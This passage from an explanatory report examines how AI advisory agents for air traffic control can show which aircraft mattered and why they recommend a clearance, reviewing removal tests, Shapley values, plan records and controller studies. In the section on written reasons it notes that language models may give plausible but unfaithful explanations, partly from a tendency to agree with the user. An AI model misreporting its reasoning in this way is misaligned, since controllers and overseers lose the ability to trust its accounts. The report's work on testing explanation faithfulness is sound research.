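A more direct method is to rerun the system without each aircraft in turn and compare the recommendations. Without A, the agent recommends nothing. Without B, it recommends that A descend. Without C, it still recommends that S climb. The list is therefore A and B. With 20 other aircraft in the sector, this takes 20 extra runs, which would be quick for a network as small as Bluebird's. Falcon would have to repeat its search for each run.

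Removal can also test lists produced by other methods. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers remove whatever an explanation marks as critical and see how far the agent's performance falls, then remove what it marks as unimportant and expect little change. For a controller's display, comparing recommendations makes more sense than comparing performance, because removing B changes the recommendation but the agent would control the remaining traffic just as well.

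In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) used removal to test attention in PlanT 2.0, a network that plans a self-driving car's speed and path from a list of surrounding objects. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed each object in turn and measured the change in the plan.

PlanT's plans vary slightly with the order in which the objects are listed, even when none is removed, so Lusvarghi and Gozalvez first measured this variation. They then counted an object as relevant only if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second or moved the path by more than 1.5 metres on average. Reordering alone produced changes that large in only about 1% of cases.

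They compared the results with three ways of combining attention weights: taking only the last layer, adding up all the layers, and multiplying through the layers to follow how information spreads. None found all the relevant objects, and settings that caught more of them also marked more objects that made little or no difference. Researchers often use only the last layer, but this gave the worst results throughout.

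Attention worked well on straight roads with a single lane in each direction. It was less accurate on roads with several lanes and at intersections, where there is more than one way to respond to a hazard. A sector with crossing routes and aircraft at several levels is more like an intersection. The study covered one driving model and no aircraft, so it doesn't show how often attention would fail in air traffic control. But it is a good reason not to accept the weights as a list of relevant aircraft until somebody has compared them with the effect of removing aircraft from the input.

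A network's attention also depends on the reward used to train it. In *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026), a driving agent whose reward included a penalty for getting too close to a collision often gave more attention to other road users than one trained with a minimal reward, even when no collision threatened. This agent's attention to others correlated only modestly with collision risk, averaging 0.29 over 31 scenarios, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A system may therefore highlight an aircraft partly because of how it was trained, and not only because of the current risk.

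Removing one aircraft at a time can also miss aircraft that affected the recommendation. Suppose that two aircraft are at level 340, B 3 miles ahead of A and D 3 miles behind it. B and D are 6 miles apart, so they are properly separated, and either one is enough to stop A descending. If the agent removes only one of them, the other still blocks the descent and the recommendation stays the same. Both would therefore be left off the list, although together they are the reason for moving S. Removing aircraft in pairs would find them, but it would take 190 more runs for 20 aircraft and would still miss three aircraft that blocked a descent in the same way.

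Removing an aircraft can also create a traffic situation that was not in the policy's training. If A is waiting at flight level 350 only because B is below it, a situation with A still at that level and nothing below may be rare, and the policy's response may be a poor guide to how it normally produces recommendations.

The system can also make a smaller change by moving an aircraft instead of deleting it. This produces contrastive explanations, which describe a change that would have altered the advice. For example, a controller who reads "if B had been 10 miles further back, A would have descended instead" learns that B mattered and roughly how much room A needed.

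A gradient measures how sensitive a system's output is to a tiny change in each input. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) reports gradients for an agent that steers one aircraft around a circular no-fly zone by turning 5 degrees left or right or going straight on. The output was the agent's estimate of future reward for its best action. This estimate was most sensitive to the zone's position while the aircraft was passing it, and to the distance to the target near the end.

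It is an early experiment, with no other traffic. The result is also questionable if the no-fly zone, which Mehmeti and colleagues place in the middle of the grid, stayed there throughout training. The agent would then have had no chance to learn what a different position means, and the gradient would measure its reaction to a change it had never encountered.

Even with a well-trained agent, gradients could miss B. If B moved forward by a tenth of a mile, it would still be under A and the agent would still recommend the climb, so the gradient for B would be close to zero, as it would be for C.

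### Shapley values

Shapley values deal with the case of B and D by considering every combination of aircraft. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players according to what each one contributes. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, apply them to the probability that an agent will choose a certain action. Suppose that there are n aircraft besides S, and let f(G) be the probability of the climb when the agent knows about only the aircraft in group G. The Shapley value of aircraft i is

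> φᵢ = Σ [ |G|! (n − |G| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(G and i) − f(G) ]

where the sum covers every group G that leaves out i, and |G| is the number of aircraft in it. Put more simply, reveal the aircraft to the agent one by one, note how much the probability changes when i appears, and average this over every possible order.

With just A and B, the probability of the climb is 1 if the agent's input includes both aircraft and 0 otherwise. Whichever is added second raises the probability from 0 to 1, so each gets a value of 0.5. When D is present too, the agent recommends the climb if its input includes A and at least one of the others. Adding A raises the probability from 0 to 1 unless A comes first, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so A gets 2/3. B and D get 1/6 each, whereas removing aircraft one at a time gave both of them 0.

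The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because n aircraft form 2ⁿ groups, or 1,048,576 for 20 aircraft. Beechey and Şimşek work with separate features of the situation, such as a position or a speed, and the total is far higher if each aircraft has several of these. To reduce the computation, designers can group the features by aircraft or estimate the values from a sample of groups. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, uses sampling.

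Beechey and Şimşek propose FastSVERL, which trains one network to estimate what the agent would do with partial information and another to predict the Shapley values directly, so that a new situation needs little further computing. They prove that the predictions would be exact if the networks were flexible enough and training found the best possible solution, but real networks will fall short of that.

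Errors may also be hard to notice. The values should add up to the difference between what the agent does when it can use every feature and what it does when it can use none. FastSVERL ensures this by spreading any discrepancy equally over all the features, so the total is right even if A has been given some of the credit that belongs to B.

It is harder to define what it means for the agent not to know about an aircraft. Beechey and Şimşek average the agent's behaviour over the situations it normally encounters that match what it does know, rather than deleting the unknown features. If the agent knows about A and not B, they average over situations in which A is where it is now and anything might be below it.

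Suppose that something does block A's descent in 30% of such situations, so the agent recommends the climb with probability 0.3 when it knows only about A. Suppose also that it almost never recommends the climb when it doesn't know about A. A's value then rises to 0.65 and B's falls to 0.35. The agent and the traffic are the same as before, and only the treatment of missing information has changed. Even an exact Shapley value therefore depends on how its designers chose to treat missing information, and a controller is unlikely to know what they chose.

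Some evidence suggests that people find such displays useful. *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control* (Hamm, 2026) used SHAP to highlight the aircraft that most influenced a reinforcement learning agent's decisions. This was one of three kinds of explanation tested with 26 participants from industry and science. Their understanding improved by 19% to 61%, depending on the task, and their trust rose by 0.22 on a five-point scale. These results are weak evidence of faithfulness, since people may understand and trust a clear display that highlights the wrong aircraft.

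### When the list is wrong

An aircraft can be missing from the list for different reasons. The agent may never have received data on it, or may have received the data and not used it. The agent may also have accounted for the aircraft correctly while the method that produced the list missed it, as a direct conflict test misses B. A controller who sees only A highlighted cannot tell whether the agent took B into account. She might decline a good climb because she thinks the agent overlooked the obvious descent for A.

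The opposite mistake, listing an aircraft that the agent did not take into account, is more dangerous. Suppose the agent has not accounted for aircraft E, which is at level 360 on S's path. A list without E accurately reflects what the agent considered, and gives the controller a chance to notice that the recommendation is bad. If a separate program added E to the list because it was nearby, she would lose her only clue to the error.

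Any list that a separate program calculates carries this risk. If a designer runs an ordinary conflict test alongside a neural network, the test will often highlight the aircraft the network took into account, because both process the same traffic. The two will tend to differ in situations that are unusual for the network, where the controller most needs to know what it has missed. Comparing the list with removals over many recorded situations would show how often they differ, provided the removals include groups of aircraft like B and D.

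Lists can also be too long, sometimes because a test has no sensible time limit. A test that looks ahead indefinitely will flag every faster aircraft that is following a slower one at the same level. Simple arithmetic supports the controllers who dismissed a catch-up speed of 12 knots as irrelevant. At that speed, an aircraft 10 miles behind another needs 25 minutes to close to 5 miles. Flying 8 miles a minute, it will cover 200 miles in that time and will probably have left the sector.

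Adding aircraft that are relevant to other relevant aircraft has the same effect in busy traffic. If S involves A, A involves B, and B involves two more, the list has four aircraft on it, whether or not the last two matter much to S. Stopping after A would leave out B. A display could instead draw a line from S to A and another from A to B, so the controller sees that B matters because of A. It could also start with the aircraft whose removal would change the recommendation, and show the rest only when she asks for them.

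### Comparing the list with her own scan

However the system produces its list, the controller can judge it only if she has her own idea of which aircraft matter. The controllers in the study by Procter and colleagues decided from moment to moment which aircraft they considered relevant and compared these with the ones on the display. The display saves the controller from guessing which aircraft the agent considered, but she still has to scan the traffic.

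For "S, climb to 360", the controller would look along S's path at its present level and at the new one, and check what would stop A from moving instead. If she finds A and B and the display shows the same two, she has some reason to think that the agent has dealt with the situation she sees. This match is weaker evidence than two controllers agreeing independently, especially if she looked at the display first and then searched for reasons to include those aircraft.

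An extra aircraft on the list is worth a quick look, because the agent may have found a problem she missed or, like Hawk, may be too cautious. An aircraft she thinks is relevant but doesn't see on the list needs more care. If E is at 360 and unmarked, the agent may have failed to consider it or worked out that it will be well clear by the time S arrives. The list doesn't show which, so she has to check E herself before she accepts the climb.

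## How can a system show why it recommends an action?

Even a complete and accurate list of relevant aircraft doesn't give the controller a reason for the climb, because an agent that recommended turning S behind A would also highlight A and B. The list shows the constraints, but not the agent's goal or why it chose the climb over the turn.

### Plans and past clearances

The most direct way to show an aim is to show what the agent intends to do next. Falcon's display draws its plan for an aircraft on the radar picture as magenta lines. In words, the plan behind "S, climb to 360" might be:

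> S climbs to 360 now and crosses above A. Once clear, S descends to 350 for the next sector. A stays at 350 until there is room below it, then descends to 340.

The controller can see from the descent that the climb is only for the crossing. She can also learn from what the plan leaves out. If she knows that S must leave at 350 and the plan includes no descent, the agent has probably missed the agreement.

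A plan shows only what the agent currently intends, and an agent that replans as the traffic moves may never issue the later clearances. The plan also leaves out the alternatives. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) point out in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* that a plan conveys how to reach a goal but not the reasons for the choices in it. The plan above, for example, doesn't explain why A stays where it is.

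Hawk doesn't plan beyond its next clearance, so its display shows only a list of current and past clearances. Procter and colleagues suggest that controllers can infer from this history whether Hawk is behaving as if it had a plan. But a controller may infer too much. A human colleague who climbed aircraft S for a crossing would already be thinking about getting it back down, whereas Hawk will deal with the exit level only when one of its rules requires it, which may be later than the controller expects.

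### From conflict to clearance: Agent Mallard

A system can also record how it got from a problem to a clearance. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes Agent Mallard, a rule-based Bluebird agent designed to keep such a record. It is for airspace where aircraft follow fixed GPS-guided routes, with a parallel lane 3.5 nautical miles to each side. Aircraft stay within a mile of their lane, so two aircraft in opposite lanes are always at least 5 miles apart.

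Mallard repeats the following cycle every few seconds:

1. It makes a baseline plan for each aircraft in the sector or due within 15 minutes. The plan ignores other traffic: climb to the preferred level, follow the route, and descend as late as the agreed exit allows.
2. It simulates all the plans together in the digital twin, up to an hour ahead, with different winds and pilot response times. It also simulates 15 minutes of radio failure, during which aircraft carry on under their last clearance.
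3. It takes the earliest conflict and classifies it by the two aircraft's vertical movement, relative heading and relative speed.
4. It finds the step in the plans that caused the conflict, and looks up a ranked list of strategies for that class of conflict.
5. It replaces that step with the first strategy on the list, leaves the rest of the plans alone, and simulates the whole sector again.
6. If a new conflict appears, it tries to resolve that one as well, to a maximum depth of three changes. If it fails, it undoes the latest change and tries the next strategy. This is called backtracking. It accepts the first plan that keeps every aircraft separated.

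If no strategy works, Mallard sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a human controller.

Suppose that S and A are on crossing routes in this kind of airspace. Mallard's general library ranks a descent above a climb, so Mallard might first try sending A down to 340. The simulation would then show the conflict with B. Under the published algorithm, Mallard would next look for a way to move B, such as a descent to 330. If that were safe, it would recommend that A and B both descend, without testing the climb. It would reach "S, climb to 360" only after failing to repair A's descent and any other strategy ranked above the climb.

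The record of the second case might read:

> Aircraft S and A are on crossing paths, both in level flight at similar speeds. Moving A to flight level 340 would put it in conflict with B. Moving B to flight level 330 would then put B in conflict with other traffic, and the system found no other fix. Moving S to flight level 360 creates no conflict.

Because this record consists of the steps Mallard took, it is faithful, while a separate program's account may not be. It can also show that Mallard had no good reason to reject an alternative. If Mallard recommended the two descents, the controller could see that Mallard had never tried the climb, so its advice would be no evidence against moving S instead.

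The record doesn't explain why descents rank above climbs. The developers and controllers who compiled the library would have to write down the reason alongside each strategy. The record also depends on the accuracy of the simulation. If the digital twin has S climbing faster than it really can, the record can accurately report a simulated result of "no conflict" that is wrong.

Mallard's developers have built prototypes of two displays. The detailed one is for training and reviewing decisions afterwards. It links each conflict to its class, the chosen strategy and the resulting changes, and the user can replay these step by step. The one for live traffic shows intended paths, clearances ready to issue, and conflict alerts with suggested solutions, and the controller can ask for the reasoning. The developers had not tested either display with controllers when they wrote the paper. UK controllers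 and instructors had reviewed the strategies in structured walkthroughs and found the logic broadly familiar, although their comments led to changes in the ranking.

### Why this and not that?

A controller who asks why the agent is moving S probably means "why S rather than A?" *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton's point that every "why" question contains an implicit "rather than". Krarup and colleagues illustrate this with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything.

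The reason for the climb similarly depends on the alternative:

- **Rather than doing nothing:** S and A would pass 2.1 miles apart at the same level.
- **Rather than descending A:** B is directly underneath.
- **Rather than turning S behind A:** the turn would use more fuel.
- **Rather than waiting:** S has to reach 360 within about 4.8 minutes, and a late start leaves less room for a slow climb.

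To find out what people ask about plans, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants plans from three domains. The participants asked 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why". About 90% of all the questions compared some part of the plan with an alternative. The most common type, with 75 questions, was why the plan included an action at all. Another 35 questions were about why it used one action rather than another.

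The participants already knew the planning problem well. When engineers introduced automated planning for drilling, users at first asked mostly about how the system worked, then asked about particular decisions once they understood and trusted it. A controller new to an agent might do the same.

Krarup and colleagues answer these questions by turning them into constraints. The planner solves the same problem again with the constraint added, and the user compares the two plans. According to *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019), the comparison should show which actions stayed the same, which were removed, which were added, and the difference in cost.

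Suppose the controller asks, "Why not descend A?" The agent must then look for a safe plan in which A descends to 340 before S arrives. If it may move only S and A, it will find none, and the display can give B as the reason. If it may also move B, the safe plan that uses the least fuel might be to send B down to 330 first. The fuel figures in this table are invented.

| | S climbs to 360 | A descends to 340 | B descends to 330, then A to 340 |
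|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Kept | Lost between A and B | Kept |
| Extra clearances | 2 (S up, and later down again) | 0 (A needs the descent anyway) | 1 (B down) |
| Extra fuel | 40 kg | 0 kg | 60 kg |

Compared with the climb, the plan in the last column removes two clearances for S, adds one for B and uses 20 kg more fuel. Both plans include A's descent, but it comes earlier in this one. The controller now knows that descending A is possible but requires the clearance for B and the extra fuel, and she might accept that if S's crew had reported turbulence at 360.

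With only the middle column shown, the climb would have looked unavoidable. A designer can make almost any recommendation look good by comparing it with a bad enough alternative, so a fair comparison uses the most efficient safe version of the controller's own plan.

Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) apply a similar rule to ships in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* Their collision avoidance system compares its proposed manoeuvre with the ship's original course and with one alternative, such as a turn to port. To make the comparison fair, the system picks the manoeuvre of that kind that it rates best. The researchers chose the kind of alternative in advance, but three of the four officers who tried the display wanted to choose it themselves. One said that slowing down was rarely worth comparing, because ships seldom reduce speed to avoid a collision unless they have to.

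A comparison made this way justifies the recommendation but may not show what caused it. For example, Falcon's search might never have included descending A. A comparison calculated afterwards would still help the controller decide about the climb, but it would not tell her whether Falcon had detected the problem with B.

### How the aims were weighted

In the table, the climb uses less fuel and the two descents need fewer clearances. To choose between them, an agent must decide how much fuel a clearance is worth. Let w be the number of kilograms of fuel the agent would burn to avoid giving one extra clearance. Then

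> cost = extra fuel + w × extra clearances
>
> climb: 40 + 2w
>
> two descents: 60 + w

The costs are equal when w is 20. If w is 10, the climb costs 60 and the two descents cost 70, so the agent recommends the climb. If w is 30 and the traffic is the same, the climb costs 100 and the two descents cost 90, so it recommends the descents.

"The climb costs less" is an incomplete reason unless the controller knows how the agent weighted saving fuel against limiting clearances. She might weight them differently, since each clearance takes radio time and a readback, which matter more when the sector is busy. If the display showed "Saves 20 kg of fuel but takes one more clearance", she could apply her own weights without seeing the formula.

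Separation should be a fixed limit, as in the formula above, and not part of this trade. A plan that breaks the limit is then rejected however much fuel it saves. Some systems instead add risk to the total as another penalty. The controller needs to know which kind she has, because in the second a large enough saving could in principle make up for a smaller safety margin.

Jose and colleagues' system adds up seven costs, including collision risk, breaches of the collision regulations, and departures from the planned speed and course. To explain a choice, it compares the proposed manoeuvre with the alternative on each cost and displays only the one with the largest difference in favour of the proposed manoeuvre. It expresses that cost in terms a navigator can use, such as the closest distance between the ships or the number of a rule.

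This makes the explanation short but one-sided. For the climb and the two descents, with w at 10, it would mention the 20 kg of fuel and leave out the additional clearance. A controller deciding whether to decline the recommendation needs to know the main disadvantage at least as much as the main advantage.

The four officers watched videos of four encounters at sea and accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre in each. They rated the explanations helpful for understanding the system's reasoning, but were less sure that they had enough information to decide. The explanations also seemed to add to their workload. One officer paid little attention to them in the first encounter because the path on the map was clear enough, while another thought they would help most when several ships were involved. Since all the officers saw the explanations, the study can't show whether the explanations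 improved their decisions. Jose and colleagues also caution that some of the officers' enthusiasm may have been due to novelty.

In reinforcement learning, the weights are part of the reward used in training. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* points out that a needlessly sharp turn may result from how the reward balances safety against staying near the route, rather than from the current traffic. Breaking the reward into its parts is mainly useful to developers and regulators, who can change the balance or object to it. A controller who learns that the agent generally puts too much weight on staying near the route still has to decide about this turn.

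No breakdown of a recommendation can show an aim that the designers left out. Controllers like traffic to follow standard flows on tidy headings, and Mallard's developers consider such preferences extremely hard to express in a cost function. An optimiser that lacks these preferences may produce a plan that scores well by its own measure but looks erratic to a controller.

### Reasons in words

A written reason can state an aim that is hard to draw on a map, such as "so that A can still leave at 340", or a fact that is not on the radar, such as an agreement with the next sector. Jose and colleagues use fixed sentences in which the program fills in the distance or rule. A large language model (LLM), which generates text by predicting what comes next, can answer follow-up questions too. Some researchers have also used one to choose the clearance.

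In the master's thesis *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning*, Andriuskevicius (2024) connected language models to an air traffic simulator. The models could look up the traffic, issue commands and consult a library of lessons from earlier attempts. The best configuration resolved all but one of 120 conflict scenarios, with up to four aircraft each, and explained its decisions in fluent English. However, the success rate does not show whether the explanations gave the real reasons for the decisions.

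Fluent wording can mislead people about the quality of a system's decisions. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), nine models played the controller in realistic exchanges. They "often sound like controllers without making correct decisions". When given a sample transcript, eight models sounded more like a real controller, but the scores for their answers did not improve. The paper recommends keeping current models out of the control loop and using them for jobs such as drafting routine transmissions.

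Even when a system's decision is right, the reason it gives may be plausible without being the actual reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the internal processes that produce their outputs, so their explanations are unlikely to be genuine introspection. The models may also give coherent but misleading reasons because of bias or a tendency to agree with the user.

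Researchers therefore test explanations against the system's behavior. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test that changes one detail of the input. If the decision changes, a faithful explanation should mention that detail. To test an agent that recommends clearances, one could change only S's airline. If the advice switched from the climb to a turn but the explanation still mentioned only separation and fuel, the explanation would fail the test.

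*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help predict its decisions. Other models predicted the decisions first without the explanations and then with them. The explanations improved the predictions for every model in the study, and the best models' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is good evidence that the explanations contained real information about how the models decide, though most of the wrong predictions stayed wrong.

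*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to change an input in a way that would change their own answer, then checked whether the answer changed. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no steady improvement with size beyond a modest level of ability. It also cites two studies from 2025, one by Siegel and colleagues, who found that larger models were more faithful, and one by Matton and colleagues, who found the opposite.

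The disagreement may come partly from the tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions vary with the task and the model. None of these figures measures how often explanations of clearances are wrong.

An air traffic control provider can avoid much of the problem by having a planner such as Mallard choose the clearance and using the language model only to put the planner's record of that choice into a sentence. The language model could still omit or invent details, but an engineer could check the sentence against the record. No such record exists when the language model makes the decision itself.

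### Helping the operator before there is a recommendation

All these techniques start with a finished recommendation and justify it. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, argue that this makes people reason backwards, from the answer to the evidence, and that supporting people's own reasoning from the start would be better. They tested the idea in a flight simulator with 32 airline pilots, who had to choose another airport when they could not continue to their destination.

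Eight pilots used each of four versions of a tablet display:

- The baseline version listed nearby airports with their runways, weather, distance and fuel on arrival.
- The recommendation version ranked the airports in an emergency, recommended up to three, and highlighted the criteria they failed to meet.
- The continuous version highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight and never recommended one.
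- The combined version gave hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed while the pilots were on their way there. The system recommended Hanover but did not allow for the other diverted flights, which were filling it up. Six of the eight pilots with recommendations alone chose Hanover without considering the traffic. So did four with continuous support, three with the combined version and one with the baseline. Only the difference between recommendations alone and the baseline was statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that continuous support causes less overreliance than recommendations do. The highlights also misled some pilots. Several found it hard to ignore a red mark for a slightly wet runway, even though they knew the wetness was harmless.

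The study only partly supports the idea that recommendations save time, which operators often lack. After an engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds faster on average than those with the baseline, compared with about 99 seconds faster for continuous support and 119 for the combined version. When a passenger had a heart attack, recommendations alone were no faster than the baseline. The combined version was 82 seconds faster than recommendations alone, although the evidence for this difference was weaker. Pilots using the combined version had often picked an airport before the emergency, so they could take the recommendation as confirmation, while pilots without this preparation had to check the same recommendation first.

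For a controller, continuous support might mean marking level 340 as occupied beneath A before S comes near. When the conflict arises, she already knows that A cannot descend, and "S, climb to 360" confirms what she was about to do. But the pilots had one rare decision to prepare for, while a controller may have a dozen aircraft and a new conflict every few minutes. Reading hints about all of them could take her more time than it saves. The later ship study by Jose and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because every officer started from a proposed manoeuvre.

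Zhang and colleagues also noted that three pilots wondered why the system had recommended a particular airport, while 17 asked exactly what its assessments included, such as whether the fuel figure allowed for the final reserve. They were trying to work out whether the information suited their purpose.

### Judging the plan

A system can show the operator plans, comparisons and weights, but she has to supply the standard for judging them. Anyone can see that two flight paths don't cross on a map, but it takes a controller to notice that the plan works only if aircraft S climbs fast enough, and so doesn't ensure separation.

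A layperson also cannot tell when a plan is safe but poor. She would not know that an aircraft should be back on its own navigation by now, that the next sector's controller will object to receiving aircraft S at flight level 360, or whether a clearance is worth 10 kg of fuel or 30.

Sometimes the professional's best option is not among those the system compared. In the third encounter of the ship study, two vessels were approaching head-on, and the display showed why the proposed manoeuvre was better than the alternative. Three of the four officers declined the manoeuvre. They wanted to call the other ships and then take a different course that broke a collision rule.

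## What did controllers make of these displays in simulations?

Air traffic controllers, like those ship's officers, judged advice against what they would have done themselves. Three projects have tested such displays with controllers. In Project Bluebird, controllers thought aloud while they watched Hawk and Falcon. In MAHALO and ARTIMATION, both funded by the European Union, controllers responded to proposed solutions while researchers varied how much the display revealed about each one. More explanation did not make controllers more willing to use the advice in either European project, though this may not be entirely due to the explanations.

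### Thinking aloud about Hawk and Falcon

Procter and colleagues ran the Bluebird sessions to improve the displays rather than score them. They wanted to know whether the agent picked out the right aircraft, whether its clearances made sense given those aircraft, and how both affected the controllers' trust.

One of Hawk's mistakes shows the display working well. Hawk had treated an aircraft the controllers called TomJet as relevant because a faster aircraft was catching up with a slower one at 12 knots. At that speed the gap shrinks by one nautical mile every five minutes, so a pair that starts well apart will normally leave the sector before reaching the 5-mile minimum. But a pair only 6 miles apart would reach it in five minutes, and the controller would have to act. Procter and colleagues do not give the gap in this case, but the controllers had the radar picture in front of them and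 were certain that TomJet had never been relevant.

Hawk needs some rule for catch-ups, since Carvell and colleagues list catch-up conflicts in the agents' syllabus, but the controllers complained that it reacted to a very slow one. Because the display marked the aircraft, they could identify the error and its probable cause. Without the mark, they would have seen only the error's effects, such as an unnecessary clearance, and would have had to guess the reason.

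The display was less useful for AKK8, which Hawk kept on headings though the controllers saw no need for it. An aircraft on an assigned heading stays on it until the controller issues another instruction, so the controller has to remember it, and it often flies further than necessary. The controllers could see that Hawk had not released AKK8. But Hawk plans only its next clearance, so the display could not show when or under what conditions it would release the aircraft. The controllers knew what was wrong with the handling of AKK8 but, unlike with TomJet, could not work out why.

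Falcon shows a complete plan for each aircraft. Controllers saw the benefit of this but found Falcon harder to follow than Hawk. One remarked that Falcon also showed its plans for all the other flights, and that "it is a lot to interpret".

Counting the pairs of aircraft suggests why. If three other aircraft are relevant to the subject aircraft, a controller using Hawk compares the subject aircraft with each of them, which makes three pairs. Falcon optimises all four plans together, so she has to consider six pairs. Each plan may also include several turns and changes of level. Two magenta lines that cross on the map are harmless if the aircraft reach the crossing at different times or levels, so she has to imagine where each aircraft will be at each stage. A bend in one line may also be there because of an aircraft on the other side of the sector.

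The kind of solution Falcon produces probably adds to the difficulty. Carvell and colleagues observe that its solutions are further from the techniques taught to trainees, because it is more likely to search for highly optimised paths than for orderly, repeatable ones. A controller who can recognise a standard manoeuvre at a glance has to trace an unfamiliar one from start to finish.

The agents' past performance also affected trust. One controller said that when an agent repeatedly failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft, "you build up a sort of increasing amount of negativity towards it". Procter and colleagues concluded that transparency lets controllers decide whether an agent deserves trust, but does not guarantee that they will trust it.

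These findings are preliminary. Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part, and they did not run the same traffic without the displays. The agents issued their own clearances, so nobody had to accept or decline one. A controller running the sector would have less time than an observer to discuss a puzzling heading, because other aircraft need attention. The study is good evidence of what controllers notice and object to, but it can't show whether the displays would improve their decisions.

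### Were the controllers right to be wary?

The controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling. Grades on the training-college exam, a separate check on that judgement, were mostly poor.

| | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Falcon, January 2025** | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| **Hawk, January 2025** | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
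| **Hawk, August 2025** | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

Instructors grade every run on a four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and write down their reasons. The assessor then reads all the reports and looks for patterns rather than applying a fixed pass mark. A small, isolated mistake is unlikely to fail a candidate, but repeated errors may. Hawk's six failures to ensure separation in August formed such a pattern.

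Carvell and colleagues also tested whether instructors agree. They collected 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors score each run independently. Kendall's W, which is 0 when there is no agreement about the ranking and 1 when everyone ranks the runs identically, was 0.64. This was well above the result for randomly shuffled scores, but short of full agreement. The instructors were about as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring trainees.

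The controllers' low trust could therefore have been justified. A display that led them to rely on Hawk as it was in January 2025 would have made their decisions worse, even if they liked the display.

In their published complaints, the controllers criticised Hawk for being too cautious about TomJet and for over-controlling AKK8, but the assessor failed it for not being cautious enough, because it left aircraft on clearances that did not guarantee separation. A list of relevant aircraft is poorly suited to revealing this fault, since an agent may identify the right aircraft and still issue a clearance that works only if the subject aircraft climbs quickly. The controllers may have been right to withhold their trust but missed the most serious reason to do so.

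The comparison is also imprecise, because Procter and colleagues do not say which version of Hawk the controllers watched, and Falcon has no grades later than January 2025.

### MAHALO: advice in the controller's own style

If controllers compare advice with their own solution, a designer could try to make the two more alike or to explain the advice better. MAHALO compared these approaches in an experiment that Westin, Borst and colleagues carried out in Italy and Sweden and report in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*.

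It began with a session in which each controller solved 36 short conflicts by hand: six traffic situations, six times each. The researchers used these solutions to prepare three types of advice:

- **Personal advice** imitated the way that particular controller had solved the conflict.
- **Group advice** imitated the controllers as a group.
- **Optimised advice** ignored their preferences. A learning algorithm chose it to keep the aircraft separated with little deviation from their routes.

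Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an agent that handled the routine traffic. When two aircraft were in conflict, it advised a new heading for one of them. The least informative display showed only a line for that heading. The next added a solution-space diagram, which marks in red the combinations of heading and speed that would bring the aircraft too close to another. The fullest display also had a written explanation, which included the intended distance between the two aircraft as they passed.

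Every controller worked through all nine combinations of the three types of advice and three displays for each of two conflicts, for a total of 18 runs in a varied order. Controllers could accept the advice, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its level. The Swedish controllers could also reject the advice outright and move the other aircraft.

The researchers recorded this response, how long it took, and how much the resulting gap between the aircraft differed from the one the advice aimed for. The controllers rated their agreement with the advice and their workload from 0 to 100. They used six-point scales to rate how closely the advice resembled their own solution and how well they understood why the system had suggested it.

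Published counts of the participants differ. Westin and colleagues report 34 controllers, two of whom had faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) gives 35 in its abstract and 36 in its introduction.

Each controller contributed 36 solutions to the training data. The Italian data contained 720 solutions, so it came from 20 controllers, and the combined data contained 1,296, so it came from 36. The other 16 controllers must have been Swedish, which matches the number in a project news item, MAHALO's *SIM2B data collection completed*. Probably 36 controllers attended the first session, 34 took part in the main experiment, and 32 provided usable results. The figure of 35 fits none of these stages and may be a mistake.

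### Matching mattered, but not always as expected

The type of advice had a main effect (an effect averaged over the three displays) on agreement in three of the four tests, which covered two conflicts in each country. It also affected how far controllers departed from the intended gap in the same three tests, and workload and response time in one test each.

Westin and colleagues do not report standardised effect sizes, but one can calculate a common measure, partial eta squared, from their test statistics:

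> η² = (F × df₁) / (F × df₁ + df₂)

Here F is the test statistic, and df₁ and df₂ are its degrees of freedom. The result, which runs from 0 to 1, is the variation associated with the type of advice divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. For agreement in the first Italian conflict, it is (8.68 × 2) / (8.68 × 2 + 34), or about 0.34. Researchers often call anything above 0.14 large.

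| Conflict | Which advice controllers agreed with more | Effect size for agreement | Average departure from the intended gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, paths crossing at 68° | Optimised, over personal and group | 0.34 | Optimised 0.54 miles, group 1.52, personal 1.62 |
| Italy, 134° | No overall difference | Not calculable | No significant difference |
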